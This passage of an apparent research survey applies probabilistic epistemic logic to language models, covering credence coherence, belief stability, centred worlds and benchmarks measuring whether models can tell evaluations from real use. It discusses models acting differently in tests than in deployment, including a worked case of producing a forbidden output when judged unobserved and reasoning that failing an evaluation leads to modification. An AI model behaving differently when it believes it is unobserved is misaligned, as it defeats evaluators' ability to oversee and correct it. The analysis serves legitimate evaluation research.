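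More reasoning did not make answers more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, and when a different wording of a question led the same model to reason for longer, the gap was no smaller. In every model, large gaps went with inaccurate answers. This is partly because two different figures for the same probability cannot both be right, but it means one can spot some unreliable answers without knowing the truth.

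### Does confidence follow the evidence?

An agent that conditions on evidence becomes more confident of φ if the evidence is more likely when φ is true than when it is false. It becomes less confident in the opposite case, and irrelevant evidence leaves its confidence unchanged. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested these rules on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, both long since superseded. They asked questions with and without an accompanying passage and had the model state its answer and its confidence. These are the results for GPT-3.5-turbo on science questions:

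| Passage | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 67% |
| Supports the right answer | 0.94 | 84% |
| Conflicts with the right answer | 0.83 | 57% |
| Supporting passage plus some conflicting sentences | 0.95 | 85% |
| Belongs to a different question | 0.71 | 53% |

Supporting evidence raised confidence, as it should. Conflicting evidence made the answers worse but had little effect on confidence here. Of all the combinations of model and method that Kim and colleagues tried, it significantly lowered only GPT-4o's stated confidence. Irrelevant passages, which should have made no difference, caused the largest drop in confidence. Accuracy fell too, so the lower confidence was at least warranted. In a further test, both models stated higher confidence when a passage cited an authoritative source than when it cited an anonymous post, but their accuracy did not always improve.

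The results for conflicting evidence are hard to interpret because the confidence figure refers to whichever answer the model gives, and a misleading passage can change that answer. On school mathematics problems, conflicting passages raised GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. The model may well have adopted the wrong solution in the passage and then been confident of that. The law concerns the probability of one fixed claim before and after the evidence, so higher confidence in a new answer does not break it. A stricter test would ask for the probability of a specific claim both before and after the model sees the passage.

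### Which beliefs hold up?

Two beliefs can have the same probability and still differ in how easily new information overturns them. Leitgeb's theory of belief requires a belief to stay probable whatever compatible information the agent learns. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) turn this all-or-nothing condition into a score in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. For a statement φ that the model believes, they estimate the probability of φ given each other statement that the model does not reject. The score is the proportion of these statements that leave φ above the threshold for belief.

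They applied it to 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The probabilities came from probes of the network's activations while the model processed φ alone or a sentence of the form "Given x, φ". Beliefs about cities were the most stable, with a typical score of 0.88, against 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. The probability of φ alone accounted for less than half the variation in stability. Different models tended to have the same unexpectedly fragile beliefs, and larger models were not consistently more stable.

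Dies and colleagues trained the probe to classify "Given x, φ" as neither true nor false when x is false, and their score counts only the probability of "true", so it differs from an ordinary conditional probability. If the model gives x a 40% chance of being false, a coherent set of probabilities leaves at most 60% for "true", even if x has nothing to do with φ. A low score can therefore result from doubt about the other statements, even if they don't count against φ. With an alternative estimate that corrects for this, most scores were close to 1, although the two methods ranked beliefs in broadly similar ways.

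To see whether the score predicts behaviour, Dies and colleagues asked the models to judge statements true or false, then challenged each judgement three times, as a disagreeing user might. They compared pairs of beliefs with nearly equal probability but different stability, and found that stability adds a little to probability as a predictor. After a challenge, the probability of the original answer changed more, on average, for the less stable belief in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The study measured changes in either direction, rather than whether the model switched answers. The effect was small, typically an extra 1 to 3 percentage points per challenge, and was clearly distinguishable from zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations.

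The same study measured coherence inside the network. At most 0.21% of the pairs of statements had exactly coherent probabilities, but making them coherent typically required an adjustment of only 1.5 percentage points for statements about cities and about 5 or 6 points for the other subjects.

### What incoherent answers show

When a model's answers break the laws of probability, the model may have no credences, its credences may be incoherent, or the method may have measured them badly.

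Hofweber and colleagues call a person with contradictory beliefs irrational, because she falls short of a standard that applies to her, and a toaster arational, because no such standard applies to it. They argue that a model trained only to predict text is also arational, because the texts contradict one another and reproducing them faithfully doesn't require coherence. Training for truthfulness changes this, because true statements describe the world, which contains no contradictions.

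Incoherent answers alone do not show that a model is arational. People's probability judgments are also incoherent, and we do not conclude from this that people lack degrees of belief. Coherent answers do not prove that a model has credences either. In many of Potash's items, the prompt contains everything needed to calculate the answer. A model that calculates each probability correctly will give coherent answers for that reason alone, as a spreadsheet would.

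Poor measurement certainly explains part of the incoherence. In Matta and colleagues' experiments, the same model looked almost free of violations or full of them, depending on the method used to measure its beliefs. They point out that a violation shows only that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the method misreports them, or both. If a method gives the same result for every paraphrase and the violation remains, they attribute it to the beliefs. This is reasonable, but a method that fails the paraphrase test is not necessarily at fault, because the model may have no single credence that holds across wordings.

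We can allow for variation by describing the model with ranges instead of exact numbers. Suppose that, depending on the wording, a model gives *test* a probability between 0.62 and 0.75 and ¬*test* a probability between 0.28 and 0.36. A measure with P(*test*) = 0.69 and P(¬*test*) = 0.31 fits both ranges, and "at least 0.6" is a safe description of the model's confidence in *test*. But if the model gives both *test* and ¬*test* probabilities between 0.58 and 0.62, no measure fits, and rewording the question will not help. Potash's results include cases of both kinds. On the tasks he used, one probability measure is a good approximation for the most coherent models but a much rougher one for Gemini and Haiku. No single correction would remove the discrepancies, because they differ from item to item.

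### Reasoning about what others believe

So far we have used the laws to describe the model. Whether the model can apply them, for example to work out what somebody else knows or believes, is a separate question. A thermostat satisfies S5 but cannot answer a question about knowledge, and a model with incoherent credences might still solve a puzzle about who knows what.

The simplest case is a person who states a belief, which may be false. KaBLE, a benchmark that Suzgun and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether models allow for this. One of its tasks has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always "yes", but they found that even capable models answered "no" more often when X was false. The models seem to treat belief as factive, like knowledge.

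Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, offer a different explanation. They gave the task to 10 open-weight models and replaced "believe" with other expressions, 18 in all. With "believe", accuracy was 28 points higher for true claims than for false ones. The difference was 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

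They conclude that the models often check whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it. This would also explain the reversal, since a model that checks the facts will tend to reject a doubt about a true claim and accept a doubt about a false one. When the written reasoning was mainly fact-checking, the models answered correctly for 25% of false claims, compared with 76% otherwise. For expressions of positive belief such as "believe" and "think", telling the models not to check the facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, and telling them to check the facts lowered it to 37%.

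The models can therefore separate belief from truth much better than the original task suggests. When told not to check the facts, they still made mistakes on about a fifth of the false claims, so confusion about the task may not fully explain their errors. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading proprietary models.

Harder problems require reasoning about several agents at once. In the muddy children puzzle, each child sees the others' foreheads but not her own. The father announces that at least one child is muddy and then asks repeatedly whether anyone knows if she is muddy herself. Every answer, including "I don't know", eliminates possible worlds. With two children, if only one is muddy, she sees a clean forehead and knows at once that she is muddy. If both are muddy, neither knows in the first round. Each can then reason that the other would have known if she had seen a clean forehead,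 so both know in the second round.

Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, generated 1,400 puzzles of this type with ten agents, one played by the language model. Some used well-known stories like the muddy children, and others used new ones, such as gymnasts who do not know whether they have reached a final. In half of the puzzles, each agent could see everyone else, and in the other half, who could see whom was chosen at random. The nine models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025.

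When everyone could see everyone else, most of the models did well, and changing the story made little difference. This rules out simple memorisation of the famous versions, but the models could still have succeeded by picking up a simple rule instead of tracking what each agent knew. Gabay and colleagues asked each question only in the round where the answer first becomes certain. In that round, answering "no" if anyone has already said that they know, and "yes" otherwise, solves every puzzle of this kind.

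With random lines of sight there is no such shortcut, because the agents work out their own states at different times and for different reasons. The prompt includes the announcement that at least eight of the ten agents have the property in question, which leaves 56 possible worlds. For each earlier answer, the model must then determine in which of these worlds the agent would have given it. Accuracy fell sharply for every model. The story now affected the accuracy of some models. GPT-5 did better with the new stories, while its smaller version, GPT-5-nano, did better with the classic ones.

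The sharp drop is evidence that these models relied partly on familiar patterns, but the random puzzles are also longer and more laborious, and an error at any step can make the answer wrong. Gabay and colleagues produced the correct answers with a conventional program that deletes worlds round by round. They suggest testing models that can use an external tool to keep track of the worlds, which would help show whether the models fail to understand what the other agents know or only lose track of the worlds.

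## What does the operator say about a model's own situation?

K^b *test* means that the model knows its probability for "this conversation is an evaluation" to be at least b. After an artificial-looking prompt, the model in the example gives *test* odds of 9 to 4, a probability of about 0.69. Suppose that 60% of evaluations but only 20% of real conversations mention a folder called "sandbox", and that within each group the rate is the same for artificial-looking and ordinary prompts. A mention of the folder is then three times as likely in an evaluation, so seeing one raises the odds to 27 to 4, a probability of about 0.87. K^0.8 *test* is now true, but K *test* is still false, because some real users with artificial-looking prompts also mention such a folder.

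If the folder is missing, the odds of an evaluation fall to 9 to 8 and the probability to 0.53, because a missing folder is half as likely in an evaluation (40%) as in real use (80%).

Without the assumption of independence, multiplying the odds by 3 could count the same evidence twice. If the folder's name were what made a prompt look artificial, every artificial-looking prompt would contain it, and noticing it would leave the probability at 0.69.

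### What the formula leaves out

K^0.8 *test* can be true even when *test* is false, since 13% of conversations with both cues are with real users. The formula sets only a minimum probability, so a model that is certain it is in an evaluation also satisfies it.

The formula also doesn't show why the probability is high. It might be high because of the folder, because the developer stated in the context that this was a test, or because training made the model tend to assign a high probability to being tested in any context. To find out whether the folder is the cause, a researcher would have to remove it and see whether the probability changes.

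Finally, K^b alone does not determine what the model will do. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) argues that action depends on both an agent's probabilities and the values it places on outcomes, and K^b covers only the probabilities. Suppose a model values some forbidden output at 1 unit in real use and −c units in an evaluation. At odds of 27 to 4 in favor of a test, the output has a positive expected value only if c is less than 4/27, or about 0.15. One model with K^0.8 *test* might therefore produce the output while another avoids it, and a third, which values outcomes the same in tests and real use, might behave the same in both.

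### Three conditions for situational awareness

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is running in. Berglund and colleagues define it formally by three conditions, using their answer-based definition of knowledge. If we replace that definition with K or K^b, we get the following:

| Condition | With K | With K^b |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the facts about how developers build, train and test models like it | K φ for each such fact φ | K^b φ for each such fact φ |
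| The model knows that an input comes from training exactly when it does | K *training* ↔ *training* | *training* → K^b *training*, and ¬*training* → K^b ¬*training* |
| If the model knows that output y would earn the highest reward, it produces y | K(*y is best*) → *the model outputs y* | K^b(*y is best*) → *the model outputs y* |

The condition on facts is much weaker with K^b, because K^b can hold for each fact without holding for their conjunction.

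With K, the condition on recognising training is very demanding. If it holds at every world, each information cell must lie entirely inside training or entirely outside it. If a cell contained both a training world and a world outside training, the model would know *training* at the training world, so *training* would have to be true throughout the cell, including at the world outside training, which is a contradiction.

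K^b doesn't relax this for any b above 1/2. K^b φ has the same truth value throughout a cell, so if the condition held at every world in a mixed cell, the model would have both K^b *training* and K^b ¬*training* there, and the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. We can instead relax the requirement that the condition hold at every world. If we put *test* in place of *training* in the evaluation example, with b = 0.6, the condition holds at w1 and w4 but fails at w2 and w3. The model then recognises its situation in 90% of conversations, the combined weight of w1 and w4.

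Even that percentage can mislead. If only 2% of conversations were evaluations, K^0.6 ¬*test* would hold for the model in every conversation, even after an artificial-looking prompt. The model would be right 98% of the time but would never recognise an evaluation.

The condition about reward concerns action as well as knowledge, and it works poorly when knowledge is probabilistic. Suppose a cautious answer earns a reward of 1 in an evaluation and 0 in real use, while a plain answer earns 0.9 in an evaluation and 1 in real use. The cautious answer is best exactly when *test* is true, so K^0.6(*the cautious answer is best*) holds after an artificial-looking prompt. But its expected reward is 0.69, against 0.93 for the plain answer. A model that maximised expected reward would give the plain answer and fail the condition.

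A model that knows everything about its situation but doesn't pursue reward also fails the condition, although it seems odd to call it unaware. Berglund and colleagues include the condition as a way to observe self-locating knowledge, which their informal definition requires explicitly. A model might know that models of a certain type get high scores by producing y, but it can use this fact only if it also knows that it is a model of that type. Berglund and colleagues compare this to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medication. He won't look for the medication until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt.

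### Worlds with a marked position

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and fixed his own sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) explains, replacing "I" with a name does not help, because if Perry had forgotten that he was John Perry, he could believe that John Perry was making a mess and still walk on.

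Lewis turned this into an argument against treating beliefs as sets of worlds. He imagined two gods who know which world they inhabit, and so know every proposition that is true at it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something that no set of worlds can represent.

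Language models can literally be in the gods' position, because a developer can run many copies of one model at once. Suppose two conversations have identical contexts, but conversation 1 is an evaluation and conversation 2 is real use. Both contexts completely and accurately describe this arrangement. Each copy then knows everything relevant about the world, but neither knows whether its own conversation is the evaluation. At this world, *test* has no single truth value, because it is true in conversation 1 and false in conversation 2.

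The remedy is to evaluate formulas at a pair (w, i), where w is a world and i is a marked position in it, here a conversation. Philosophers call such a pair a centred world. Because the two conversations have identical contexts, (w, 1) and (w, 2) are accessible from each other. *Test* is true at the first and false at the second, so K *test* is false at both. The truth rules for K and K^b stay the same, with centred worlds in place of worlds. The four worlds in the evaluation example were already centred worlds. Each row of the table described "the prompt" and "the conversation", which makes sense only if one conversation is marked as the model's own.

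Lewis concluded that the object of a belief is a property that the believer ascribes to himself. This covers ordinary beliefs too, because someone who believes that snow is white ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where snow is white. "Being in an evaluation" is a property that some conversations in a world have and others lack, so it corresponds to no set of worlds.

A model cannot get a self-locating belief from general facts alone. Lewis discusses Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library who reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library. To find out where he is, he must combine what he reads with something about himself, such as what he can see from where he stands. Similarly, a model may have learned in training the general fact that every conversation opening with a certain sentence is an evaluation. The context supplies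 the self-locating fact that this conversation opens with that sentence, and together the two facts give K *test*.

A position has no obvious definition. Liao's *What Are Centered Worlds?* describes two options: a point in space and time, or a person at a time. The first fails for individuals who share a location, and the second fails for time travellers. Both also have problems with ordinary uses of language models. One chip can process several conversations at the same moment, so a place and time may not single one out, and "this model at this time" describes every conversation the model is having. A single conversation at a given stage is a safer choice.

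Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that Perry's example reveals anything special about the self. They point out that someone can look for Clark Kent while standing next to Superman, and will change his behaviour on learning that they are the same man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this may show that self-locating beliefs require no new theory of propositions, but not that there are no such beliefs. The dispute matters little here, because a structure that cannot distinguish conversation 1 from conversation 2 cannot represent the model's ignorance under any theory of propositions.

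### Knowing of oneself and knowing under a description

A model can know that some model is being evaluated without knowing that it is the one. Naumov and Pavlova (2025), in *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness*, present a logic that can express the difference. Its formulas are true or false of an agent at a world, so φ stands for a property such as "is under evaluation". There are three operators:

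- K φ is true of agent a at w if a has the property φ in every world that a cannot distinguish from w. It means that a knows φ about herself.
- D φ is true of a at w if every world that a cannot distinguish from w contains some agent with φ, possibly a different one in each. Philosophers call this awareness *de dicto*, or under a description.
- R φ is true of a at w if some agent has φ at w and is present in every world that a cannot distinguish from w. This is awareness *de re*, of the thing itself.

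In Naumov and Pavlova's example, Ann leaves a museum in Singapore after ordering a self-driving taxi. She sees a car in front of her and gets a message that her taxi has arrived. The car is an unmarked police car, and the taxi is around the corner. For all Ann knows, the car in front of her is the taxi and there is no other car. She is *de re* aware of a police car because that car exists both in the actual world and in the world where it is her taxi, even though she doesn't know it belongs to the police. She is *de dicto* aware of a taxi because there is one near the museum in both worlds, but she is not *de re* aware of one because the car around the corner exists only in the actual world.

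Now suppose that there are two models, Kestrel and Heron, and that Kestrel's context states truthfully that exactly one of them is under evaluation. That model is Kestrel, but Kestrel cannot tell. D *evaluated* is true of Kestrel, since both worlds it cannot rule out contain a model under evaluation. K *evaluated* is false, since in one of those worlds Kestrel is not under evaluation. R *evaluated* is trivially true. Kestrel is under evaluation and is present in every world it considers possible, so it is *de re* aware of a model under evaluation, namely itself. The same holds for any property, and φ → R φ is an axiom of the logic. Every evaluated model therefore counts as "aware of an evaluated model" in this sense, even if it does not suspect that it is being evaluated. Of the three operators, only K concerns what the model knows about its own situation.

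The three operators also obey different laws. K satisfies factivity and both introspection principles, as in S5. If D φ holds for an agent, the agent knows that it does, but this fails for R. For example, Ann is *de re* aware of a police car but does not know that she is, because there is no police car in the other world. Naumov and Pavlova prove that their axioms are sound and complete.

The logic has no probabilities, but one could add a probability space for each agent at each world and define K^b as before. A more serious limitation for language models is that an agent's accessibility relation links worlds, not positions within a world. If we describe Lewis's gods with a single world, K wrongly implies that each god knows which mountain he lives on, because he lives there in the only world he considers possible. Adding a second world in which the gods have changed places doesn't help,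 because by hypothesis they know which world is theirs. For copies of a model in identical conversations, accessibility has to link the first copy's position in world w, written (w, 1), with the second's, (w, 2).

### A model that may have been released

Conditioning, the usual way of updating probabilities, runs into difficulty with centred worlds, although Lewis expected the move to centred worlds to change very little in decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that self-locating propositions change their truth values over time, while conditioning never lowers a probability of 1. Someone who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon could never come to believe, by conditioning, that noon has arrived. Conditioning the original prior on the agent's present local state avoids this problem, but only if that state occurs at most once in each possible history. A model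 may not meet this requirement, because copies of it can be in the same state many times.

Suppose a developer either releases a model or shelves it, with equal odds. There are 100 evaluation conversations either way, plus 900 real ones if the developer releases the model. All the conversations start with the same text, so a copy of the model that has read only this text cannot rule out any of them. How likely is it that its conversation is an evaluation?

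One rule divides the probability between the worlds first, then equally among the conversations in each world. Release has a probability of 1/2, and in that case a tenth of the conversations are evaluations. Shelving also has a probability of 1/2, and then all of them are. So

P(*test*) = 1/2 × 0.1 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.55.

The other rule weights each world by its number of conversations. Because the two worlds started out equally likely, all 1,100 possible conversations get the same weight. Of these, 200 are evaluations, so P(*test*) = 200/1,100, or about 0.18. The probability that the developer released the model rises from 0.5 to 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91.

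The same disagreement arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga introduced to the philosophical literature in 2000. Beauty falls asleep and the experimenters toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after the first waking they erase her memory of it. When she wakes, the worlds-first rule gives heads a probability of 1/2, while counting wakings gives it 1/3.

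Meacham (2008) develops a worlds-first rule. The main argument for it is that the model has learned nothing that favours release, since some copy would have read this text whether the developer released or shelved it. Counting conversations, by contrast, makes the model more confident of release merely because release involves more copies. With 900 million real conversations instead of 900, the model would be practically certain of its release before seeing any evidence about it.

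The argument for counting is that it matches the frequencies. If many developers faced such a choice, about 18% of the conversations would be evaluations. Suppose the model pays 0.55 in every conversation for a bet that returns 1 if the conversation is an evaluation. If the developer releases the model, the copies together pay 550 and get back 100. If it shelves the model, they pay 55 and get back 100. The average loss is about 200, whereas a price of 0.18 roughly breaks even. But if a bookmaker offers the bet in only one randomly chosen conversation per world, 0.55 is the fair price.

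Measuring accuracy leads to the same division. One proposal listed in PhilArchive's *Results for 'Self-Locating Belief'* is to choose the credences with the lowest expected inaccuracy, and the proposal covers Sleeping Beauty and a version with duplicates. Let every copy give *test* the credence p, with an inaccuracy of (1 − p)² in an evaluation and p² in real use. If we add up the inaccuracy of all the copies in a world, the expected total is

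100(1 − p)² + 450p²,

which is lowest at p = 0.18. If we take the average over the copies in each world instead, the expected value is

0.55(1 − p)² + 0.45p²,

which is lowest at p = 0.55. So the appeal to accuracy doesn't settle the matter until we decide whether a world with ten times as many copies should count ten times as much. For researchers who compare a model's stated probabilities with frequencies in a log of conversations, it should, because the log counts conversations. The evaluation example also counted them when it assumed that 20% of all conversations are evaluations.

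The worlds-first rule has a further difficulty, which appears when the model gets more evidence. It can condition the resulting probabilities in the usual way, or it can apply the rule afresh, dividing each world's probability among the conversations that fit all the evidence so far. Suppose, as before, that prompts look artificial in 90% of evaluations and 10% of real conversations:

| Rule | P(*test*) at first | P(*test*) after an artificial-looking prompt | P(*released*) after learning only that *test* is true |
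|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds first, then conditioning | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Worlds first, applied afresh | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Counting conversations | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

With conditioning, a model that learns it is in an evaluation becomes fairly sure that the developer shelved it, although there are exactly 100 evaluations either way. This seems wrong, particularly if the evaluations take place before the developer decides. Applying the rule afresh avoids this result, but the model can then expect, before learning anything, that its confidence in release will rise on average. It starts by giving release a probability of 0.5, which will stay at 0.5 if it learns that it is in an evaluation and rise to 1 if it learns that it is not. Counting conversations avoids both problems. The model starts at 0.91, and will move to 0.5 if it learns that it is in an evaluation and to 1 if it learns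 that it is not, so its expected probability is still 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 1 = 0.91.

Both rules divide each world's probability equally among conversations that the model cannot tell apart. *Against Self-Location* (2024) distinguishes "pure" self-locating credences, which concern one's position within a world, from superficially self-locating ones, and argues that no way of assigning the pure kind is rationally required. If that is right, neither 0.55 nor 0.18 is required. The even odds of release still give a lower bound without being divided any further. There is a 0.5 probability that the developer shelved the model, in which case every conversation is an evaluation, so the probability of *test* is at least 0.5 and the model has K^0.5 *test*.

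### Does better reasoning increase situational awareness?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, argue that any general improvement in a model's logical reasoning also increases its situational awareness, or at least never reduces it. The rules of inference do not depend on the subject, they point out, so a model that reasons better about medicine or chemistry will also reason better about itself. They illustrate this with three chains of inference:

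- **Chain A:** Systems trained on human ratings produce outputs that people prefer. I produce such outputs. So I was probably trained on human ratings.
- **Chain B:** Safety evaluations involve increasingly sensitive questions. The questions in this conversation are becoming more sensitive. So it is probably a safety evaluation.
- **Chain C:** Developers retrain systems that fail evaluations, or do not deploy them. This is a safety evaluation. So if I fail here, I may be modified.

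According to Sahoo and colleagues, a weak reasoner manages only chain A, while a stronger one links all three chains and draws conclusions about what its own behaviour will lead to.

Chains A and B are presented as deductions, but neither is valid. Even if all evaluations have a feature, other conversations may have it too. Chain B can still be good probabilistic reasoning if it accounts for how often real users ask such questions and how common evaluations are. If the pattern is as strong a cue as an artificial-looking prompt, the conclusion has a probability of 0.69 when 20% of conversations are evaluations and 0.16 when 2% are. In the second case, "probably" is false.

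Chain C then drops the word "probably" and treats the conclusion of chain B as certain. This hides uncertainty that would remain even if the faulty step were replaced with a valid one. Suppose the premises are that every conversation with this pattern is an evaluation, that this conversation has the pattern, and that developers retrain or withhold systems that fail. If the model knows that each premise has a probability of at least 0.9, the conclusion is guaranteed only a probability of at least 0.7. This lower bound falls with every uncertain premise that a stronger reasoner adds to the chain.

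The proof of the main theorem relies on the claim that better inference never removes a conclusion the model could already reach. This is true of deduction from fixed premises but not of probable conclusions, because a better reasoner takes more of the evidence into account, which can lower a conclusion's probability. Suppose a model sees an artificial-looking prompt, overlooks whether there is a "sandbox" folder, and gives *test* a probability of 0.69. After further training, it takes into account whether the folder is there. When the folder is missing, as it is in 52% of conversations with such prompts, the model gives *test* a probability of 0.53, so K^0.6 *test*, which was true before the training, is now false.

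Sahoo and colleagues could reply that situational awareness means being right, not being confident. The improvement does make the model more accurate on average, lowering its expected squared error for *test* from 0.21 to 0.18. But in an evaluation without the folder, the improvement moves the model's probability away from the truth.

Reasoning also cannot supply information that the model lacks. In the example without the folder, even a perfect reasoner can only give *test* a probability of 9/13. If two copies of a model have the same context, one in an evaluation and one in real use, neither can work out which it is by reasoning. Chains A and B need a premise with "I" or "this conversation" in it, and, like Lingens, the model has to get that premise from its own position. Sahoo and colleagues assume that models have some premises about themselves, citing current models' ability to identify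 themselves as AI systems. Such premises are enough to start reasoning, but they may not be enough to distinguish a test from real use.

It is also an empirical question whether a model that reasons better about other subjects will reason better about itself. A learned model may apply a rule better to some subjects than to others, even if the rule is valid for all of them. In the puzzles that Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund generated, changing the story changed some models' accuracy even though the logic stayed the same.

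These objections do not refute the weaker claim that training which improves general reasoning will often help a model draw correct conclusions about its situation. Nobody has a method that reliably prevents this. Sahoo and colleagues propose a "Mirror Test", a set of tasks that would measure each level of situational awareness before and after any training meant to improve reasoning. The test would have to record falls in confidence as well as rises, and check both against the model's actual circumstances. Sahoo and colleagues do not claim that current models are dangerously aware of their situation or that research on reasoning should stop.

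## What do experiments show about models' beliefs about being evaluated?

Language models can tell evaluations from real conversations considerably better than chance. But researchers usually measure how well a model ranks conversations by how likely they are to be tests, and a good ranking is compatible with almost any value of b in K^b *test*.

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) was an early test of this ability and covered seven components of situational awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) describes one of its tasks, 400 questions that test whether a model can tell if its developers are currently overseeing it.

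In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues built a benchmark from 1,000 transcripts of whole conversations from 61 sources. A model reads a transcript and answers questions about whether it comes from an evaluation or real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine frontier models reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives a human figure of about 0.92 for the same benchmark.

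AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with a tie counting as half. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve".) If p⁺ is the score of the evaluation and p⁻ is the score of the real conversation, then

AUROC = Pr(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ Pr(p⁺ = p⁻).

Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three evaluations, and scores of 0.6 and 0.2 to two real conversations. The evaluation has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of an evaluation and a real conversation, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5.

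### A newer benchmark

EvalDetectBench uses newer evaluations and more varied real conversations. It contains 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Li and colleagues tested twelve models released between April 2025 and March 2026. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

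Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, each with two possible answers, and its score was the share of answers indicating that the transcript came from an evaluation. Needham and colleagues had used the same five questions for every model, after selecting them for GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues instead chose questions for each model from a list of 20, using the set that worked best on a fifth of the transcripts. This raised the AUROC by up to 0.08 for some models and made no difference for others. A poor result with fixed questions may therefore be due to the questions as much as to the model.

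A model can also give opposite answers to different questions about the same transcript. On two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that the motive was to measure a model's performance, but nearly always answered that the transcript came from a test suite. These answers do not strictly contradict each other, since a test can consist of useful tasks.

A model that always gives its best guess can get a score of 1 without being certain, so the score is not the model's probability for *test*.

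### Why AUROC cannot fix b

Suppose we square all five scores in the small example. The evaluations now have scores of 0.81, 0.49 and 0.16, and the real conversations have 0.36 and 0.04. The order is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But only one conversation now has a score of at least 0.6, down from three. If the scores were probabilities that the model knew, K^0.6 *test* would now be true in one conversation instead of three.

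The same holds for any strictly increasing function g. Since g(p⁺) > g(p⁻) exactly when p⁺ > p⁻, and ties remain ties, neither term of the formula changes.

The problem arises even for a model that reasons perfectly. In the evaluation example, the model's probability for *test* after an artificial-looking prompt is 0.69 if 20% of conversations are evaluations, but 0.16 if only 2% are. The AUROC is 0.90 in both cases, but K^0.6 *test* is never true when the share is 2%.

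Li and colleagues chose AUROC partly because of this property. A question that mentions evaluations may make a model more inclined to answer "evaluation" about every transcript, but a uniform shift doesn't change the ranking. This makes AUROC more useful for measuring whether a model can distinguish the two kinds of conversation, but less useful for measuring belief, because the shift may be a change in how probable the model considers an evaluation.

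Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open-weight models an explicit cue that a test was under way. For Qwen3-14B in its reasoning mode, the cue barely changed the ranking, lowering the AUROC by only 0.006, but it made the scores less accurate as probabilities, raising the Brier score (their average squared error) by 0.063.

### Calibration and the base rate

To give b a definite value, we need scores that are calibrated for a stated base rate, which is the share of all conversations that are evaluations. *E-valuator* (2025) defines calibration by the condition

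Pr(Y = 1 | S = s) = s,

where S is the score and, in this case, Y = 1 means that the conversation is an evaluation. Of the conversations with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% must be evaluations. Squaring the scores would break this condition.

In epistemic logic, if the model's local state is its score and the prior is the actual mix of conversations, calibration means that conditioning on a score of s gives *test* a probability of s. A model with a calibrated score of 0.7 therefore has K^0.7 *test*, where K describes the information the model holds. Its own degree of belief could still differ, for example if it is wrong about how common evaluations are.

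Calibration alone does not make a score informative. A model that gives every conversation a 0.2 probability of being an evaluation is perfectly calibrated if 20% of conversations are evaluations, but its AUROC is 0.5. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), which tests whether agents can recognise impossible tasks, therefore reports the AUROC together with the Brier score and a calibration error. It calculates the calibration error by sorting the scores into ten bins and comparing each bin's average score with the actual frequency.

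The chance that a conversation flagged as an evaluation really is one depends heavily on the base rate of evaluations. Suppose a detector flags 90% of evaluations and 10% of real conversations. If 5,000 out of 10,000 conversations are evaluations, it flags 4,500 evaluations and 500 real conversations, so a flagged conversation has a 90% chance of being an evaluation. If only 100 out of 10,000 are evaluations, it flags 90 evaluations and 990 real conversations, so the chance is 90/1,080, or about 8%.

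| Base rate | P(*test*) after a flag | P(*test*) without a flag | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.90 |

The artificial look of a prompt is a detector with exactly these rates, so the middle row repeats the figures from the evaluation example.

We can convert a calibrated probability from one base rate to another by changing the starting odds, but only if the detector still flags 90% of evaluations and 10% of real conversations in the new setting. This is a strong assumption, and Li and colleagues warn that their real conversations, which come from public sources, probably don't match any company's traffic.

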